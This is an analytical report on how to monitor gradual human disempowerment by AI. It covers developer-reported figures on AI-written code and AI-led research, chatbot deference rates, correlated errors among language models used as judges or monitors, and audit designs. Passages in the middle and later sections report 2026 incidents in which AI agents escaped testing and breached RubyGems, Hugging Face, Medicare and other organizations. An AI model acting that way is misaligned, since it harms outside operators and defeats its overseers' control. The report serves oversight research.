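If AI did most of the work of designing new AI, people would have less say over what came next. The best-known figures on this come from the developers. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its Claude models wrote over 80 percent of its merged code in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September it estimated that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. OpenAI announced the same month that, by its own measurements, it had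 reached its goal of an automated research intern.

When two companies each report only on themselves, neither can see a mistake in the other's figure, so their reports don't provide overlapping checks. Their definitions also differ, so readers could learn little from a gap between the figures. Anthropic also used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led. A company may want a high figure to impress investors or a low one to reassure regulators, and outsiders can't easily tell which motive affected the figure.

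The share of code that people write is also a poor measure of their control. They may write a fifth of it and still make every important decision, or write half and approve the rest without reading it. The estimate of how much research Claude leads is more relevant but depends more on judgment.

Outsiders can estimate how much published code AI wrote. Simone Daniotti and colleagues trained software to recognize AI-written code on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and estimated that AI wrote about 30 percent of new Python functions by American contributors at the end of 2024. The same method would work on a company's private code, but outsiders would need the company's permission to run it.

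### Who can see people deferring to chatbots?

Anthropic also has the most detailed figures on people who let a chatbot decide for them. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, two of whom had helped write the 2025 disempowerment paper, analyzed about 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They used an AI system to look for conversations that might distort a user's beliefs, values, or actions.

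| What the conversation might distort | Severe cases |
|---|---|
| Beliefs, for example by confirming a conspiracy theory | About 1 in 1,300 |
| Values, for example by judging a partner's character for the user | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions, for example by scripting messages that the user sends unchanged | About 1 in 6,000 |

These rates are low, but the first still amounts to more than 1,100 conversations in the sample. Mild cases were much more common. Sharma and colleagues found that potentially disempowering conversations had become more common over the previous year. They also found that users tended to rate these conversations more favorably than others, so user complaints are likely to be a poor way to detect them.

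The study measured the potential for harm, since the researchers usually couldn't see what people did after the chat. It also covered only one company's users. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing figures that could embarrass it, but nobody outside the company can check them because the conversations are private.

Surveys provide a partial check. The Russian news site 72news.ru (2026), relaying a report by Axios, describes an August survey of 5,000 US office workers by the research company Charter. About 33 percent of executives said they trusted AI more than their own judgment, compared with 16 percent of ordinary employees. Such trust isn't necessarily a mistake, because the AI may know more about the question. The survey can't confirm Anthropic's rates or show that they are too low, because it covers people at work, while Sharma and colleagues found the highest rates in conversations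 about relationships and other personal matters.

Conversations that volunteers share could give researchers a closer check. The Allen Institute for AI has published WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from people who agreed to share them in return for free access to a chatbot. Anyone could apply Anthropic's categories to these conversations, but people who know that strangers may read them probably leave out the personal ones that matter most here.

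### Which indicators have a second source?

The website *Tracking AI Influence* gathers indicators of gradual disempowerment but, like the inflation index from Argentina's Congress, adds no measurements of its own. The table therefore includes only bodies that collect or analyze separate data.

| Indicator | Main source | Independent second source | Rests on a single source? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms' use of AI | Census Bureau survey | Yes: private and regional Fed surveys, with different questions | No |
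| Employment of young workers | Stanford, from ADP payrolls | Partly: the household survey, which measures unemployment and hiring | No for jobs in general, yes for the 19 percent gap |
| AI's share of developers' own work | Each developer, about itself | None for private code or research | Yes |
| Users deferring to chatbots | Anthropic, from private conversations | Partly: Charter's survey, which measures trust at work | Yes for what happens in conversations |

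## Would monitors of AI-driven disempowerment fail independently?

A second source for each of these indicators would help only if it missed different things from the first. Kulveit and colleagues give a reason to doubt that it would. They argue that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state together, and anyone who might monitor the loss works inside at least one of the three.

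### Can economy, culture and state correct one another?

Kulveit and colleagues think that people who lost influence over the economy may not be able to win it back by voting, even though governments regulate companies and public opinion restrains governments. One reason is that companies, governments and the public can influence each other for harmful purposes as well as good ones. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their money to shape both government policy and public attitudes to smoking. Companies that no longer needed workers or ordinary customers could lobby in the same way, and AI might find openings that human lobbyists would overlook.

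Using one system to restrain another can also create new weaknesses. Suppose a government gets most of its revenue from taxes on wages, so it needs people to be educated, healthy and fairly cooperative. If AI then does most of the work, the government could tax the AI companies and pay everyone an income. That would protect people from poverty, but they would depend on the government for income when it no longer needed their wages for revenue. A state that regulates AI-made culture likewise gains power over what its citizens see and read. Giving citizens more direct control of the state would also give whoever shapes public opinion more power over it.

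Finally, the same incentives act on all three systems, and they can produce the overall result without anyone planning it. Companies that keep close human oversight may lose business to faster rivals, and governments fear falling behind other governments. Some people with close relationships to AI systems want others to stop disapproving.

In the first two problems, trouble in one system damages the others, as when an engine explosion cut all three of the DC-10's hydraulic systems. Barriers between the systems can help with that, and *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes several, including limits on corporate political speech. Barriers would do little about the shared incentives, which affect all the systems at once, like the volcanic ash that stopped all four engines of the 747.

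The effect of shared pressures depends on how often they defeat all three systems at once. Suppose each system fails to correct a serious loss of influence with probability 0.3. If the systems fail independently, all three fail 2.7 percent of the time. If a shared pressure defeats all three 10 percent of the time and their remaining failures are independent, all three fail 11 percent of the time. Kulveit and colleagues argue that shared pressures exist and will grow, but they have no data for estimating how often these pressures would defeat all three systems.

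### Which pressures differ from place to place?

The tobacco example counts partly against Kulveit and colleagues. Researchers published evidence of the harm, governments eventually taxed and restricted cigarettes, and smoking fell in many rich countries. The correction took decades, but the industry never won over every institution. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that governments needed healthy taxpayers at the time, and that AI would remove this incentive.

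Two countries with the same AI could also lose human influence at very different rates, because they start with different institutions and sources of income. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which live off income such as oil revenue and tend to be less responsive to citizens because they depend less on their taxes. But Norway has a lot of oil and is still a democracy, which suggests that institutions established before the oil income can survive it. Researchers could learn a lot by comparing such countries.

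Competition may shrink these differences. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if only some countries give up the economic benefits of AI to protect human influence, the most powerful economies may be those whose people have the least influence. Researchers in a more cautious country could still document what was happening elsewhere, as Cavallo measured Argentine prices from Massachusetts, but they couldn't stop it.

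Institutions face different pressures too. A delivery company that decides slowly can lose customers to faster rivals within months. A court or a statistical office has no such rivals, so it can keep relying on human judgment for longer, although a minister looking for savings may object. The argument about shared incentives therefore seems strong for companies in one market and for rival military powers, but weaker for courts, universities and statistical offices. This is an inference from how these institutions work, and nobody has measured it.

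The argument also gives more reason to worry about correcting disempowerment than about detecting it. A few people may still have the data, small staff and freedom to publish needed to report a loss of influence long after most people have lost any real say, but reversing that loss requires power over companies or governments.

Most monitors share a pressure to attend to visible crises over slow problems. Sahoo argues that each emergency uses up the money and analysts a government needs for long-term work. In Sahoo's simulation, people's capacity to contest decisions falls past the point of recovery in 15 to 20 years, or in 25 to 35 years with the usual safeguards. These figures come from equations that Sahoo chose, so they are weak evidence about timing. But an agency that watches for both AI accidents and gradually increasing dependence on AI will probably send its staff to the accidents.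 Sahoo's proposal for a budget that can't be spent on emergencies seems sensible even if the simulation is wrong.

### When analysts use the same AI models

Measuring slow changes in culture and politics means going through more text than people can read, so analysts have begun to use language models. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) used several models to classify what politicians had said about migrants, and checked how often two models made the same mistake. On a score from 0 to 1 that counts both missed cases and false ones, three of the models reached only 0.33 to 0.41 for the detailed categories.

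Using models from several companies would be an easy way to add redundancy if the models made different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions and 71 models' answers to another 14,042. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time on the first set and 60 percent on the second. Picking wrong answers at random would give 13 and 33 percent.

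More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies. On the second set, Kim and colleagues' regression predicts 60 percent agreement between two models of average accuracy from different companies, and about 74 percent if each is one standard deviation more accurate. One pair, from Google and a company called Writer, matched on 99.9 percent of their joint mistakes, although the two models have no publicly stated link.

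These percentages don't show how often two monitors would miss the same failure. Models are more likely to choose some wrong answers than others, so even independent models would often choose the same one. A monitor that only reports whether something is wrong can miss a failure in just one way, so any two that miss it will give the same answer.

Kim and colleagues' simulation of hiring is closer to the problem. Up to twenty firms each used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants, and each interviewed the top quarter. With twenty firms, about 20 percent of applicants got no interview, compared with the 0.3 percent or so expected if the rankings had been unrelated. Some of them may have been unsuitable for the job, but an applicant whom one model underrates still can't count on the other nineteen firms to notice the mistake.

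Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy. Two independent models that are each right 90 percent of the time will be both right or both wrong on 82 percent of questions by chance. If they actually match on 91 percent, they have covered half the distance from 82 to 100, so their similarity is 0.5:

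(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Goel and colleagues' version also treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for how confident each model was. They had nine models judge answers written by 39 models. The judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between marks and similarity. Some of the higher marks were deserved, because the similar models were often more accurate. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

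Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Question difficulty explained little of this trend. The researchers measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions and could not show what caused the trend.

This kind of bias could hide disempowerment. Suppose a government uses a language model to check whether officials were right to follow an AI adviser. If the model makes the same mistakes as the adviser, it will approve the bad advice, and officials who have stopped thinking for themselves will appear to be making good decisions. This is an inference, since Goel and colleagues did not study government decisions.

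### Do newer models make more independent mistakes?

Two studies directly measured correlations between AI models' errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were logically related, and took the majority view of 100 people as correct. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) asked models which of two answers was better. Both convert the average correlation r between n judges' errors into an equivalent number of independent judges, n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

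| Judges | Average error correlation | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Five small open-weight models, each with two prompts (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six leading models and five small ones (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.19 | 3.8 |

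Open-weight models are ones that anyone can download and run. The three leading models in the third row were right far more often than the small ones, but their errors tended to coincide, at 7.7 times the rate expected from independent judges.

The "errors" in Kohli's result were departures from majority opinion, so the result may partly reflect differences in how people and models interpret ambiguous sentences. The equivalent number of judges is also a poor guide to misses. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. But a typical model was wrong on about 325 items, and on most of the items it missed, at least one other model had the right answer. To find those right answers, someone would have had to examine all 681 items on which the nine disagreed.

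Majority voting avoids that work but discards most of the benefit. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of questions. The majority was right on 84.3 percent, less than the best single model's 90.5 percent.

Hossain and colleagues' figures also suggest which second model to add. On one test, the three leading models in the table were wrong about 8 percent of the time and the small ones about 34 percent. By the formula for correlated misses, two of the leading models would both be wrong in about 4.8 percent of cases. A leading model and a small one, whose errors had a correlation of only about 0.07, would both be wrong in about 3.6 percent. The small model would therefore be a slightly better backup, though it would also raise far more false alarms.

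The similarity between AI models varies a good deal with the task. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini and reports an average error correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. The figure for Claude and Gemini was 0.74. But in *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), which covers 62 tasks, the correlation between Claude and Gemini was only 0.12. The two studies measured different things, so analysts can't assume that either figure applies to their own work. They would need people to check a sample and identify the mistakes the models share.

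The cause of these correlated errors is also uncertain. *Three Ceilings* (2026) cites an audit that attributes them to shared training text, training on other models' output, and similar methods of teaching models how to behave. Hossain and colleagues found that extra training on people's preferences did not make three small models' errors more correlated. They also found that errors were about as correlated between leading models from different companies as between those from the same company, so buying from two suppliers is not a reliable remedy.

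### Shared data, money and contractors

Analysts who use different models may still depend on the same data. AI developers hold the best records of how people use chatbots and how much research their own systems do. If Anthropic gave its conversation records to five universities, the universities could find mistakes in each other's calculations, but none would notice if the company had left out some conversations. A survey of users would be cruder, but it wouldn't depend on the company.

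Monitors that otherwise work separately can also depend on the same funders. Kim and colleagues tested models from Meta and Amazon while holding research awards from both companies, and Amazon's award paid for access to models. Goel and colleagues had support from the German government and Open Philanthropy, a private foundation. There is no sign that the funding affected either study. But research that needs thousands of dollars' worth of access to AI models can stop if a developer withdraws its credits, and several groups could be affected in the same year if one foundation changes its priorities.

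Companies may share a contractor as well. Engadget's *OpenAI agents hacked a software service before the Hugging Face incident* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all blamed a mistake by the same testing partner, Irregular, for escapes by AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. Although the three companies have separate staff, one outside firm could get a safeguard wrong for all of them, much as the L-1011's mechanics left the same seals off all three of its engines.

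### Who noticed the 2026 incidents first?

Several of these escapes harmed outsiders and give some evidence about who detects trouble with AI. The table covers three that involved OpenAI's agents.

| Where | When it began | Who noticed something wrong | Who traced it to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| RubyGems, a site for sharing program code | May 11 | RubyGems, within a day | Nightingale Collective, a nonprofit research group; public on September 11 |
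| DseWiki, a German site for programmers | May | Outside researchers, in early September | The same researchers |
| Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models | July 11 | Hugging Face, which disclosed it on July 16 | OpenAI, on July 20 |

RubyGems noticed the problem immediately but did not know what it was. According to Infobae's *Todos buscaron al hacker durante cuatro meses* (2026), security companies spent months treating it as a criminal attack. One analyst suspected an AI because of the attack's speed, but nobody looked for the source at an AI laboratory. A monitor can therefore detect the effects of a failure but miss its cause, which a government would need to know to prevent another.

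OpenAI was in the best position to recognize its own agents. Either it failed to do so for four months or it recognized them and kept quiet, and outsiders can't tell which. When researchers raised the RubyGems case, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used the site for "benign tasks". Infobae suggests that a company will tend to classify such incidents by what the agents were meant to do. The effect in this case was that RubyGems had to stop new registrations for four days. Nightingale has the opposite incentive, because a new group makes its name by finding what companies have not reported. This makes it a useful monitor, but somebody else should check its findings.

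In another case, OpenAI learned only in August that its agents had gained access to Medicare in June. Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had breached three organizations during tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Delays of weeks or months seem to have been common, although the public record omits cases that nobody has traced.

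Outside evaluators mostly became involved later. On August 26, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, another research group, published their own reports on the Hugging Face attack alongside OpenAI's. The two groups could explain what the agents had done, but Hugging Face had raised the alarm six weeks earlier. *OpenAI rogue agent cyberattack prompts Hugging Face CEO to demand transparency* (Shah, 2026) reports that Hugging Face's CEO asked OpenAI to release its complete records to independent researchers. OpenAI replied that it was reviewing the incident with external advisers and that its own safety committee was overseeing the review.

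These cases probably make detection look easier than it would be for gradual disempowerment. When a website stops working, its owner wants to know why. If a ministry slowly stops questioning its AI adviser, there is no outage to investigate, nobody can say when the change happened, and the officials may be pleased with the result. Moon and Boudreaux make the related point that no single change looks catastrophic, so someone has to track over many years who makes decisions.

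Slow change gives monitors more chances to detect a decline in human influence, but repeating a measurement doesn't help if its method is flawed. If a yearly survey has a 60 percent chance of missing the decline, and each year's miss is independent, the chance of missing it five years running is only 8 percent. But a survey that asks the wrong question will usually miss the decline for the same reason every year, so the chance of missing it all five years stays close to 60 percent.

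### Who chooses and pays the evaluators?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing third-party evaluators inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to doing this unilaterally, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it. Embedded evaluators could see far more than Nightingale could from outside, perhaps including incidents that never reach another company's website. But a company that admits evaluators voluntarily can presumably choose and dismiss them. They would be much more useful if they could publish findings without the company's permission.

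On September 29, President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the terms include internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Unless the companies agree otherwise, each will probably hire and pay its own auditor, as most companies do for their accounts.

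Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee the accord. On October 4 he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a "Super Intelligence Force". If Clayton's office supervises the auditors, they will face some pressure from the companies that pay them and some from a government that wants American AI to succeed. It is too early to say whether any audit has found something a company would have preferred to hide.

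Illinois has an audit law, so a company can't drop its audits when the findings are awkward. But a legal duty doesn't by itself make auditors independent. Gujarat's pollution audits were also compulsory, and the auditors became much more truthful after researchers took over choosing, paying and checking them.

Governments could likewise pay AI evaluators from a central fund, financed by a levy on developers, and assign them at random. Random assignment would work less well than it did in Gujarat because few organizations can evaluate the most advanced models, and many of their staff know each other and probably share opinions about which dangers matter. Having a team from another field repeat a sample of each evaluation would help more than choosing at random between two similar groups.

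All these arrangements also focus on dangerous behavior by AI systems. According to Moon and Boudreaux, existing evaluations don't assess how a system changes who makes decisions. They recommend that organizations test whether they could return to human decision-making if they had to. A tax office could test this by switching off its AI for a week and counting how many cases its staff could still decide. The test could reveal a loss of skill that an auditor looking only for hacking would miss.

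### Three ways to organize the monitoring

To monitor gradual disempowerment, a government could create one observatory, add the work to existing agencies, or pay several bodies to measure separately and have a hub publish every result. Nobody seems to have tried any of these for this purpose, so the comparison below is an inference from banks, statistics offices and the other cases.

| | One observatory | Existing agencies | Several measurers and a hub |
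|---|---|---|---|
| **Shared blind spots** | Nothing to compare its findings with | Different data, but perhaps the same AI tools | Fewest, if data and tools differ |
| **Effort** | Good, because the job is clearly its own | Weak, because main duties come first | At risk from free-riding |
| **Gaps** | Few within its remit | Likely between agencies | Likely, but the hub can list them |
| **Capture** | Developers need to win over one body | Harder if the agencies serve different industries | Developers must win over every measurer, but may refuse them all data |
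| **Politicization** | One appointment can be enough | Hard to spot, and one government appoints most heads | Hardest if some measurers are private or foreign |

Spreading the work over existing agencies is the cheapest option and probably the weakest. A labor department already knows about jobs and a justice department about courts, but neither would have much reason to check whether judges were relying on the same AI as the companies appearing before them. Such gaps between agencies matter because Kulveit and colleagues expect a loss of human influence in one system to affect the others. As in the Wirecard case, someone would have to be told to follow up findings that span agencies.

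Choosing between one observatory and several smaller measurers is harder, because the same budget could fund either one good body or several mediocre ones. Suppose the observatory would detect 80 percent of serious declines, and each of three smaller measurers would detect 60 percent.

| Share of the three measurers' misses with a common cause | Declines that at least one detects |
|---|---|
| None | 94% |
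| A quarter | 87% |
| Half | 79% |

The three monitors are clearly better if their misses are independent and slightly worse if half of those misses have a common cause, so their advantage depends on choosing monitors that really differ. One might survey workers, another might use payroll or court records, and a third might study conversations that users agree to share. If all three then gave their material to the same language model, much of the benefit could disappear.

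The hub's duties should be narrow. It would publish each result under the name of the body that produced it, and list what nobody is measuring. Naming these bodies would discourage free-riding, and letting them also publish elsewhere would stop a captured or politicized hub from suppressing a result.

The one real advantage of an observatory is that a legislature may give a single body the power to demand developers' records but hesitate to give it to five. In that case, the observatory could collect the records and let several independent teams analyze them under the same confidentiality rules. The teams could correct the observatory's analysis but not false or incomplete records. Some of the money should therefore go to groups that never use the developers' data, even if their figures are less precise.
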